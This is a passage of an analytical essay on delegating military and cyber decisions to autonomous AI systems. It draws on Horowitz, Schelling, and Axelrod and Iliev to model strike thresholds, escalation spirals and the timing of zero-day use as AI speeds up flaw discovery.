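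Scale AI would profit if the Pentagon agreed, which is a reason to discount its urgency. Neither of the two products it describes in most detail requires software to decide when to fire. One directs a better sensor at a suspicious signal, and the other runs thousands of simulations so that a commander can choose between plans. A larger problem with the chess comparison is that the advantage lasts only while the opponent is slow. If China also gets three moves, both sides play faster and have less time to notice a blunder. Tadross and Jonker do say that speed is useless without trust, and they propose rigorous testing.

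### What governments have promised

Official commitments are clearest for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that Congress called for the same in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, and that Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding in late 2024 that AI should not have authority over nuclear weapons. Britain and France have also publicly committed to human control, but Russia has not. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that even among governments that favour human control, there is little clarity about what "human-in-the-loop" or "meaningful human control" means.

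The rules for conventional weapons are looser. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that can be met without a person approving each attack. The political emphasis has since moved towards speed. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes how Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, followed the Pentagon's "AI First" strategy of January 2026 with a speech praising Elon Musk's rule to cut requirements and "accelerate like hell". Although a speech is not doctrine, officers can infer from it that their superiors are more likely to forgive them for moving too fast than for moving too slowly.

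### Horowitz's case for restraint

Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, takes the danger seriously but doubts that most states will be so reckless. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), he, Scharre and Velez-Green warned that unintended escalation could become more likely because of the need to fight at machine speed and because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. They also expected that careful use of autonomy could make nuclear operations safer.

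In his 2026 article, he asks why a military would choose the careless uses. Militaries want weapons that work, he argues, and a system that might attack at the wrong moment does not. The US military tests its systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to adopting it. Leaders also dislike anything that limits their options, because they want to control how far a conflict goes. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said the new B-21 would carry a crew because he liked having a "man in the loop" on nuclear missions.

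In the delegation game, these are reasons to think that $a$ is high and that governments know it. A state gains less from speed if it is confident it can retaliate, and Horowitz treats that confidence as the deciding factor. He thinks it may explain why senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. Russia, which he describes as seeing itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than states with secure forces.

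The type of government may matter too. An autocrat who fears that soldiers will disobey, or turn their weapons on the regime, can use software to rely on fewer people. Robert Work made a similar point about authoritarian regimes.

This explains well why a strong, cautious state would keep the human check on its nuclear weapons. It's less reassuring about the system as a whole, because the states with the most reason to automate are also the most likely to panic. A state's confidence can also change. Horowitz accepts that faster conventional warfare could make a government fear losing before it has time to think, and that it might respond by planning to launch on warning or by giving commanders advance permission to fire. Better surveillance could have a similar effect if it exposed missile trucks and submarines, but he doubts it will soon, because the trucks can move before a strike arrives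 and submarines are hard to track in real time.

### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz's argument depends on leaders having a reasonable idea of how often their systems fail. He expects their beliefs to go through three stages:

- *Overconfidence.* People believe that a new technology works better than it does. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results.
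- *A trust gap.* Accidents and disappointment make people too sceptical, even as the technology improves. During the American Civil War, Union generals were slow to adopt breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature.
- *Calibration.* With experience, beliefs come to match performance.

Experimental evidence supports the first stage. Horowitz cites research by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

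A holder acts on its estimate of $a$, so the stages can change the outcome of the game. If the true value of $a$ is 1.5 but enthusiastic officials put it at 0.5, they will remove a check they should have kept. During a trust gap they might make the opposite mistake and reject, for example, a warning system that would have caught a false alarm. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for stability and recommends training people in what their systems can't do.

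The three stages are a conceptual model, not a measured pattern, and Horowitz notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the early hype. Calibration also requires experience, and nobody has much experience of nuclear war. Developers release new AI models every few months, so a military that has learned one model's weaknesses may soon have to learn another's. Horowitz suggests that rapid progress could make accidents rarer. That seems right if reliability improves as quickly as the willingness to delegate, but he sees the greatest risk where enthusiasm gets ahead of reliability.

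### Automated retaliation as a threat

Speed is one reason to remove the check. Another is to show an opponent that nobody can call off the response. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win if the other driver can still steer. An automated launch system similarly removes the person who might decide against launching.

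The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Its sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the system could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. Accounts differ on whether Perimeter was ever fully operational.

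Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether full automation would make a threat more persuasive. They published a revised version of the study as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's action. Members of the public read one version, and British members of parliament read both in random order. The differences between the automated threat and the human-controlled one were:

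| Respondents | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 UK members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Support for crossing the line about 9 points lower |

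The second survey was a harder test because it left out the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The politicians' results are puzzling, since automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a computer they could not bargain with. The politicians may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters.

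The effect is modest. Automation added 0.18 points to politicians' opposition to crossing the line, measured on a seven-point scale. Replacing a vague warning with an explicit but human-controlled nuclear threat added 0.39, about twice as much. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real crisis.

The most important limitation is that the scenario ruled out bluffing by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and that the automated system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that real proof would be very hard to provide. No state would hand over its source code, and a state that could gain from the threat alone would be tempted to lie. The Lowy Institute's article credits Horowitz with a thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis. If American ships had been programmed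 to fire on any vessel that broke the blockade, the Soviets would have had to decide whether to believe it.

Leaders' dislike of tying their hands therefore discourages automated retaliation but also makes it appealing, because a leader who accepts such a risk looks serious. Bluffing is less risky if it works. The leader keeps the human check but gives the opponent a reason to think it is gone, and that belief makes removing the check attractive in the delegation game.

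### Holders without armies

Horowitz developed his theory mainly for nuclear-armed states, but he has long recognised that others would acquire the technology. The summary of his talk in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* lists non-state actors among those developing autonomous weapons. His reasons for restraint do not all apply equally to non-state actors.

These reasons are strongest for firms. A company can test its agents, and it may face lawsuits and lose customers if they damage somebody else's network. But it may also lose business to a faster competitor, and firms with every reason to test their software sometimes don't, as Knight Capital showed. Firms also have no secure retaliatory force that would let them wait out an attack. If an intruder can steal a firm's data in minutes, a defence that waits for approval may be useless. The safest compromise is probably to let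 defensive agents isolate the firm's own machines without approval but require approval for anything that affects another party's systems.

An armed group may want control over its weapons as much as a government does. A group that holds territory or depends on local support can suffer badly if its drones kill the wrong people. But it usually has no independent testers, and it may already expect a stronger enemy to destroy it. By Horowitz's logic, that fear makes dangerous automation more attractive. A commander who worries about informers may also prefer software to recruits, as an autocrat might.

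Individuals may delegate more to save labour than to gain speed. Someone who chooses when to attack a network can take all week over it, but one person can't read and approve every step that a hundred agents take. The person may also suffer very little from a misfire. In the game, $a$ measures only the harm to the holder, and somebody who runs an open-weight model anonymously could disable a hospital by mistake without facing any consequences. Most people don't want to attack anyone, and ordinary criminals have some reason to avoid attention. This makes attacks less likely, but it provides little protection once somebody has decided to launch one.

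Adding holders also makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose there are 20, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its check. A holder can be fairly confident about any particular rival, but the chance that all 19 rivals have kept their checks is only $0.9^{19}$, or about 14%. This matters less if most of the holders that remove their checks are too weak or too distant to threaten anyone. But a holder that would have trusted a lone rival may remove its own check if a single fast opponent among the 19 could do it serious harm.

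## How fear of being attacked produces an attack

An actor that lets its agents operate on their own still has to tell them when to attack. It might order a first strike out of greed or fear, and fear can start a war that neither side expected to gain from.

Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), gave the problem its standard form. A man hears a noise at night, takes his gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and this reasoning has no obvious place to stop. Each man has a reason to fire only because the other might. Schelling points out that business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the money face the same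 problem.

### The strike threshold

How much fear it takes depends on what each outcome would cost. Suppose that peace costs an actor nothing and that the other outcomes cost it the following amounts. (The letters have nothing to do with the misfire costs in the delegation game.)

- *a*: it strikes an opponent that was waiting.
- *b*: it waits, and the opponent strikes first.
- *c*: both strike at the same time.

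Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent is about to strike. Waiting then costs $pb$ on average, and striking costs $pc + (1-p)a$. Striking is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b-c}$$

The right-hand side is the strike threshold, which depends on the losses from two mistakes that Schelling also compares. An actor loses $a$ if it strikes when no attack was coming. If it waits when an attack was coming, it loses $b-c$ more than if it had struck too.

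The threshold moves a lot with the costs:

| Situation | a | b | c | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 100 | 60 | 20% |
| Faster attacks do more damage to a side that waits | 10 | 150 | 60 | 10% |
| Most forces survive a first blow | 10 | 65 | 60 | 67% |

These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. The first-strike advantage, $b-a$, is 90 in the starting case, 140 with faster attacks and 55 with survivable forces.

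Faster attacks lower the threshold only if speed hurts a side that waits more than it hurts two sides that strike together, an assumption that could be disputed. If $c$ also rose by 50, the threshold would stay at 20%. Dependence on networks is one reason to expect the extra damage to fall mainly on the side that waits. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) discusses a "capability/vulnerability paradox", in which a military's reliance on a resource that its enemy could exploit or dominate gives both sides a reason to strike first. A force of agents that needs data links and computing centres would probably suffer much more from losing them before its first move than after it.

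Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, derived an early version of the threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) and called it the "critical risk". He assumed that an actor that strikes does equally well whether or not its opponent was about to strike, so $c$ equals $a$ and the threshold becomes $a/b$. He worried that a government with a low threshold might rationally go to war over the kind of ambiguous warning that every warning system occasionally produces.

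He applied the idea to a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Few of the missiles would have survived a Soviet surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one. But they would have made an American first strike more damaging, which raises $b$ for the Soviet Union, and more attractive to Washington, which lowers $a$ for the United States, so both thresholds fall. Missiles on submarines avoid this problem because a first strike can't destroy them. They reduce their owner's $b$, and they raise the opponent's $a$ because striking first won't prevent retaliation. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces of this kind, which would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first flashing light.

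An actor can also raise its threshold by making its own surprise attack less effective. On the scale used above, the losses in one of Schelling's examples are $a=10$, $b=30$ and $c=20$, which give a threshold of 50%. If the opponent has a 60% chance of attacking for no good reason, the actor should strike. If the actor can no longer achieve surprise, attacking a waiting opponent starts an even fight. Its $a$ then rises to 20 and its threshold to 67%, so it waits. The opponent can see this and has no need to strike first in self-defence. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

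### Calculation and nerves

Schelling asked whether small fears would compound, with a slight temptation to attack on each side growing through every round of "he thinks we think". In his model, each player has a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, misjudgment or accident, and both players know both probabilities.

If each side's chance of attacking by mistake is below the other's threshold, both hold back, and each knows that the other will. If one side's chance is above the other's threshold, the other attacks on purpose, and the first side expects this and attacks too. There is no intermediate case in which their fears compound. This makes the effect of speed hard to predict. Suppose that speed lowers both thresholds from 20% to 10%. If each side has a 5% chance of attacking by mistake, nothing changes. If the chance is 15%, both sides now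 attack deliberately, whereas before only a mistake could have started a war.

The spiral does appear if the people involved are nervous, so that each becomes a little more likely to shoot as the danger from the other grows. In a simple symmetric version, let $e$ be the chance that a side attacks when it has nothing to fear, and let $m$ be the increase in that chance for each point of danger from its opponent. The chance $x$ then settles where

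$$x = e + mx, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{e}{1-m}$$

With $e$ at 1%, an $m$ of 0.5 doubles the chance to 2%, while an $m$ of 0.9 raises it to 10%. If $m$ reaches 1, the fear does not settle at any level. Schelling's equations are likewise stable only if the two sides' responses multiply to less than one.

Software doesn't feel fear, but a warning system's alarm threshold, the amount of evidence it needs to raise an alarm, can produce the same spiral. If its owner lowers the threshold, the system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Lowering it makes sense when an attack seems more likely, but it also makes the owner more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the opponent a reason to lower its own threshold. Two governments might take days to go through several rounds of this, while two agents with permission to adjust their own alert levels could do it in seconds.

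Schelling found that, under some conditions, two similar opponents would both be better off with no warning systems than with systems that each had tuned in its own interest. He doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement to give up warning systems. The dangerous part of a warning system is the rule for interpreting its signals, such as how long to wait to be sure, and outsiders can't inspect that rule. In an autonomous agent, the rule may be a single number that the owner can change at any time.

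### What a second reading is worth

Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but also raises an alarm in 1% of the periods when no attack is coming. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in any period is 0.2%. In 10,000 such periods there would be about 20 attacks, nearly all detected, and about 100 false alarms. The probability that an alarm means a real attack is therefore

$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.99}{0.002 \times 0.99 + 0.998 \times 0.01} \approx 17\%$$

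Suppose the chance that an opponent is attacking is one in six. A holder that strikes only when that chance reaches 20% does not strike. If faster attacks have reduced its threshold to 10%, it does, and five times out of six the opponent was not attacking.

Now suppose it has time to consult a second, independent system with the same error rates. If the second system detects nothing, the two readings cancel out and the probability returns to 0.2%. If it also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 95%. Whether the threshold is 10%, 20% or 67%, the second reading determines the decision.

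We can estimate the value of this time from the losses in the model. For the holder with the 10% threshold, striking at the first alarm leads to an average loss of about 18. Waiting for the second reading leads to an average loss of about 10 if the reading would arrive before a real attack landed, and about 25 if the attack would certainly land first. The holder should therefore wait unless it thinks a real attack has more than a 55% chance of landing before the reading arrives. Petrov had enough time to call the radar stations, but a human operator facing a weapon that arrives in a second would not. Even an agent could wait only if its second source provided a reading almost at once.

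Two of the assumptions are probably too optimistic. The chance of a real attack will rise above 0.2% in a crisis. If it reaches 1%, perhaps because the opponent has put its own forces on alert, the same alarm implies a 50% chance of attack. That is enough for a holder to strike if its threshold is 20%, but not if it is 67%.

The second system may also make the same errors as the first. Suppose half of the events that fool the first system also fool the second, because the two use similar sensors or run the same model. A second alarm then raises the probability of an attack to only 28%, instead of 95%. That would look like confirmation and exceed the 20% threshold, but in most such cases there would be no attack. A negative second reading would still be useful, because it would lower the probability to about 0.4%.

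### Greed, fear and the effect of more weapons

In Schelling's basic game, both players know the payoffs and see the situation the same way. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines what happens when the players see it slightly differently. In its model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack. As long as both choose peace, they enjoy its benefits and choose again. Once either attacks, war begins, and each group's losses depend on who struck first.

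Chassang and Padró i Miquel separate two motives for attacking. Greed, which they call the predatory motive, is what a group would gain by attacking an opponent that would have remained peaceful. In the notation used here this gain is $-a$, so greed is a reason to attack only if $a$ is negative. Fear, or the preemptive motive, is the amount $b-c$ that a group saves by attacking an opponent that is also attacking.

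If both groups know exactly how valuable peace is, and each knows that the other knows, only greed matters. Peace can last whenever $a$ is at least zero, however frightening a surprise attack would be. But suppose that each group has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace and can't see the other's estimate. For two equally armed groups, peace then lasts only if

$$a > b - c$$

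This is the same as requiring a strike threshold above 50%, and it holds even if the estimates barely differ.

The 50% comes from the case of a group whose estimate is right at the border, where a slightly lower one would make it attack. The opponent's estimate is about equally likely to be on either side of that border, so the group must assume an even chance of being attacked. If its threshold is below 50%, it attacks. That moves the border upwards, and a group with a slightly higher estimate faces the same problem. The process can continue until groups attack at estimates that once seemed perfectly safe.

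Of the three sets of costs in the first table, only the one with survivable forces passes this test, with a threshold of 67%. The starting case fails, with a threshold of 20%, although neither side would gain from attacking a peaceful opponent. The test is much stricter than Schelling's, because under his assumptions the starting case is stable as long as both players know that the chance of a mistaken attack is below 20%.

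The model also gives a surprising answer about arms build-ups. More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, including the attacker, which reduces greed. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, and that increases fear. The following numbers are again invented, but they show how the two effects can combine:

| Weapons on each side | a | b | c | Fear (b − c) | Strike threshold | Does peace last? |
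|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 67% | Yes |
| Moderately destructive | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 33% | No |
| Extremely destructive | 300 | 510 | 500 | 10 | 97% | Yes |

When weapons are extremely destructive, striking first hardly matters because both sides lose nearly everything. The published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), keeps the finding that weapons can weaken peace at some levels and strengthen it at others. Chassang and Padró i Miquel think this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They offer these cases as motivation and do not test the model on them.

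Autonomous agents that can disable an opponent's forces without destroying its society presumably belong in the middle of this range, where the model gives the most reason for concern, though that placement is a judgment about costs nobody has measured. Reducing the number of agents would not necessarily help. Schelling noted that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers, since a small force may be easier to eliminate in one blow.

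The stabilising effect of extreme destruction also depends on both sides believing that peace is still possible. If every outcome except peace brings a disaster that costs each side an extra 100, the threshold in the starting case rises from 20% to 73%. But an actor that is already certain of war compares $b+100$ with $c+100$, so the disaster cancels out. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could perform any human cognitive task. In his model, competitors assume their rivals will advance, so they do not wait, however large the catastrophe that would hit them all. Tan suggests that the same may be true of autonomous weapons. This seems right for actors that have given up on restraint, but a shared disaster should still give others a reason to wait.

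Unequal strength can also make peace easier. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so fear declines on both sides. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that purely defensive weapons can be harmful if only the stronger country has them, because they protect it from retaliation and so give it more reason to attack for gain.

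The promise of outside intervention has mixed effects for a similar reason. If peacekeepers are likely to arrive late, an attacker can keep its early gains and avoid a long war. But the victim's losses are also limited, so fear gives each side less reason to strike first. In the model, late intervention helps if the victim of a first strike would otherwise keep falling behind, but it can do harm if the victim could soon recover and retaliate.

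### Two swarms at close range

The two swarms that Altmann and Sauer place near each other in a severe crisis fit the model well, and each of its terms suggests a low threshold. The loss from a mistaken attack, $a$, is small because no crews are at risk and the drones may be cheap. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones and planned to 3D-print later ones in large batches. Fear, $b-c$, is large because a swarm can attack from many directions at once, so whichever side waits may have little left to fight with. Altmann and Sauer argue that low cost, the absence of casualties and the difficulty of defence together create a strong incentive to attack first.

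Suppose each swarm has a threshold of 10% and the warning system described above. If one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, its estimated probability of attack rises to 17%, and it fires. The other swarm then correctly detects an attack. Neither side was greedy, and both programs applied their rules properly to the information they had.

The software could also set off the exchange without any sensor error. Altmann and Sauer mention sudden, unexpected moves as a possible trigger. If one swarm scatters to make itself harder to hit, the other may reasonably classify this as preparation for an attack and raise its estimate of $p$. Its own precautions then raise the first swarm's estimate. Alert settings drive this version of Schelling's nervous spiral.

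A fast computer can take a hundred readings in the second before it must decide, but if they all come from the same cameras, a single glint may make every reading wrong. Independent evidence would have to come from another source, such as a satellite, a radar with a different view or a call to the other side, and most of these take longer than a second.

The scenario requires both sides to have swarms, keep them within striking distance and let them fire on a warning. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism would not work against an opponent without autonomous weapons, which fits the finding that unequal strength can reduce fear. Moving the swarms further apart would also reduce the risk by giving each side more time for a second reading.

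### Would machines be less afraid?

Supporters of autonomous weapons have a promising answer to this problem. Altmann and Sauer report their argument that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could delay returning fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. An actor could go further and order its swarm to absorb a first strike.

Such an order changes the decision rule but not the losses. A swarm that fires only after an enemy hits it has, in effect, a threshold of 100%. If the opponent knows this, the opponent's $p$ falls, because it no longer has to worry about an attack made out of fear. The order also reduces $m$ in the spiral, unless the holder lets the software raise its own alert level.

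But the fear in the model is the holder's estimate of what it would lose, not an emotion, and the holder does care about keeping its swarm. Each time an attack is real, a holder that absorbs the first blow loses an extra $b-c$, which is 5 with survivable forces, 40 in the starting case and 90 with faster attacks. The order to absorb a first blow is therefore easiest to give when forces are survivable, which is when it is least needed. The opponent also has to believe that the order was given, and Schelling's difficulty with warning systems applies here too, because nobody outside can see the order. Placing the swarm where a first blow would do little damage seems more promising, because an opponent can observe that.

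Cheap agents might make the order acceptable. If a holder can replace a lost swarm by the next morning, $b$ is lower. In the starting case, a fall in $b$ from 100 to 80 raises the threshold from 20% to 33%. But cheap agents also reduce what a holder loses by attacking. If $a$ falls from 10 to 3 at the same time, the threshold drops to 13%, which is worse than the original 20%. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the swarm protects. If it protects nothing important, the loss is little more than the price of the drones. If it guards a command centre or a missile base, $b$ includes whatever the enemy can destroy before the replacements arrive, and cheap drones hardly reduce that. A cyber capability that the enemy can make useless with a software update may be even harder to replace.

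Better sensing is the reply with the most mixed results. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, allow that advanced AI might reduce misperception, but warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger". The threshold has the same implication, because each actor compares its own belief about $p$ with the threshold, whether or not that belief is correct.

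Suppose better sensors reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, so that 10,000 periods produce about 10 false alarms instead of 100. A holder with a threshold of 10% strikes at every alarm, so it makes far fewer mistaken attacks. But each alarm now implies a 66% chance of a real attack, so a holder with a threshold of 20%, which used to ignore single alarms, will start to act on them. Its mistaken attacks on single alarms rise from none to about 10. It may well consider this worthwhile, since it will also respond in time to nearly all the real attacks, but the change is bad for its opponent. In Schelling's model, too, some improvements to a warning system lead its owner to run it at a setting that produces more false alarms than before.

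With a threshold of 67%, the holder would still wait for a second reading, but only just. Sensors that can tell a glint from a rocket flame may also be good at finding the other side's launchers and control stations, which would raise the opponent's $b$. A holder that buys them may therefore have fewer false alarms but face an opponent more willing to act on a false alarm.

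## Cyber capabilities that lose value if unused

A secret way into a rival's computers may stop working within a year, while a missile stored for that long will usually still work. Suppose Brenna has found a flaw in the software that runs Aldia's power grid, and its vendor does not know about the flaw. Security researchers call this a *zero-day*, because the vendor has had zero days to fix it. Brenna may also have used the flaw to plant a *foothold*, a hidden way to get back in later.

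Brenna can lose either of these before using it against the grid. The vendor may find the flaw and patch it, or Aldia may happen to replace the server that contains the foothold. A criminal group may discover the same flaw and use it so clumsily that everyone running the software updates it within days. The resulting use-it-or-lose-it pressure differs from the fear of a surprise attack because it can arise even if Aldia isn't planning to attack and doesn't know that Brenna is inside its network.

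### When to spend a secret

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this decision as a trade-off. A holder wants to save its capability for an important occasion, but if it waits too long it may have nothing left to use. The model has four main terms:

- *Stealth*, $S$: the probability that the capability will still work next year if the holder uses it now.
- *Persistence*, $P$: the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does not use it.
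- *Discount rate*, $w$: what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. A typical value is 0.9.
- *Value*, $V$: what the capability is worth to a holder that times its use well.

The stakes, $s$, are what the holder would gain by using the capability this year. The holder knows today's stakes and how often larger or smaller ones come up, but not when they will come. It picks a level $T$ and uses the capability whenever the stakes reach it. If $G(T)$ is the average gain on those occasions, then

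$$V = \Pr(s \ge T)\,[G(T) + wSV] + \Pr(s < T)\,wPV$$

Using the capability today yields $s$ plus a future worth $wSV$. Holding it yields only a future worth $wPV$. It follows that the holder should use it when

$$s > wV(P-S)$$

The right-hand side, which we can call the *stakes threshold*, is the future value the holder puts at risk by acting. It is an amount of gain, unlike the strike threshold, which is a probability.

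Axelrod and Iliev use a die roll to illustrate the choice between using a cyber capability now and saving it for later. Each year's stakes equal the number rolled, the discount rate is 0.9, and using the capability halves its chance of survival. If an unused capability has only a 10% chance of lasting another year, the holder should use it on any roll. If it is certain to last until used, the holder should wait for a four or higher.

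The calculation is simpler when the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The value and the threshold depend on each other, and solving for both gives

$$T = k - \sqrt{k^2-1}, \quad \text{where} \quad k = \frac{1-wS}{w(P-S)}$$

With $w = 0.9$, $S = 0.2$ and $P = 0.9$, the stakes threshold is about 0.47, so a holder passes up almost half of its opportunities. If persistence $P$ drops to 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.055 and the holder takes nearly every opportunity. The value of the capability falls much less, from 0.74 to 0.61, so it is still worth having even though the holder gains little by saving it.

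That drop in the threshold is probably too steep, because the example keeps stealth at 0.2. A vendor that removes unused flaws faster will presumably remove used ones faster too. If stealth falls in the same proportion as persistence, to about 0.07, the threshold is 0.11.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the stakes vary. States gain more from patience because they face rare events that matter far more than ordinary ones. Criminals who steal credit card numbers gain about as much on one day as on another, so they do best to use a flaw as soon and for as long as they can. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the same may be true of terrorists who simply want to cause harm. When several actors have the same flaw, the least patient one can make it useless to the others, and a state that knows this has less reason to wait.

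Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several cases. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-days. If each independently had a 90% chance of surviving the year, the chance of all four surviving would be only 66%. Stuxnet also escaped detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. All of this favoured early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. These cases are a weak test, however, because Axelrod and Iliev judged stealth, persistence and stakes after the fact, and such judgements could be made to fit most timings.

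In the model, low persistence makes a holder accept smaller gains, but it does not by itself justify an attack that would do the holder more harm than good, a limit that matters in crises. The stakes of such an attack are negative, so the holder should wait, however perishable the capability is.

### What AI does to the lifetime of a flaw

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more bug-hunting would make unused software flaws less likely to stay exploitable, leading those who hold them to use them sooner. They were thinking of a growing market in zero-days, but AI agents that search code have a similar effect.

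For a baseline, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If that were the only danger, persistence would be about 94%. With twenty times as many searches, each independent and equally effective, it would be

$$0.943^{20} \approx 31\%$$

Holders who run the same model on the same code will tend to find the same flaws, so their searches are not independent. A flaw found with a popular model is therefore more likely to be rediscovered than it would be if searches were independent, and a flaw that no current model can find is less likely to be. Memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch, are the easiest for AI to find, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). They crash the program or set off an automatic checker, so a model can confirm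 its guess with very little work. No automatic test can confirm a missing permission check or weak cryptography, so such flaws will probably last longer. If another attacker rediscovers a flaw and keeps quiet, the original holder suffers no immediate damage.

The search for software flaws has clearly intensified. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme to secure important software, the company and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly a month. Anthropic has an interest in reporting large numbers, but Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings those firms assessed. Lbath and colleagues also date the first agents that found real flaws without human help to mid-2025, and the first to do so on an open-weight model to about ten months later.

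Public records support this. In 2026 the main international catalogue of disclosed flaws received 2.3 times as many entries as in 2025. Among flaws of known age, reports of severe ones at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as common as in 2025. It's unclear how much of this is due to AI. Under 3% of the new entries name an AI system as the finder, but people may not always credit their tools.

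But a flaw can stay unpatched for months after it is found. When Anthropic first described the flaws Mythos Preview had found, over 99% of them were still unpatched. Agents can also write fixes, and engineers later withdrew only 0.53% of those written in one OpenAI pipeline. Yet Lbath and colleagues found little change in how long vendors take to fix flaws. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, the median time to a fix has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016.

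Users then have to install the fix. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, Georgetown University, 2025) describes this as the slower step. Administrators hesitate because updates can interrupt a service or break something that depends on it. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. A flaw reported today might therefore remain usable against a slow target for nine months or more.

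Attackers may be exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, although the evidence conflicts. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from a public dashboard, the Zero Day Clock, in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Lbath and colleagues, using other records, found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. The dashboard's mix of sources has changed over the years. It also counts only exploited flaws, and by July 2026 it was too early to observe a two-year delay for a flaw disclosed in 2025. That alone would make recent medians look short, so the real fall is probably smaller.

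The evidence suggests that persistence is falling for flaws in widely used software, though a general fall from 0.9 to 0.3 seems unlikely to have happened yet. The preprint by Lbath and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and AI agents did much of the work of assembling its evidence on what models can do.

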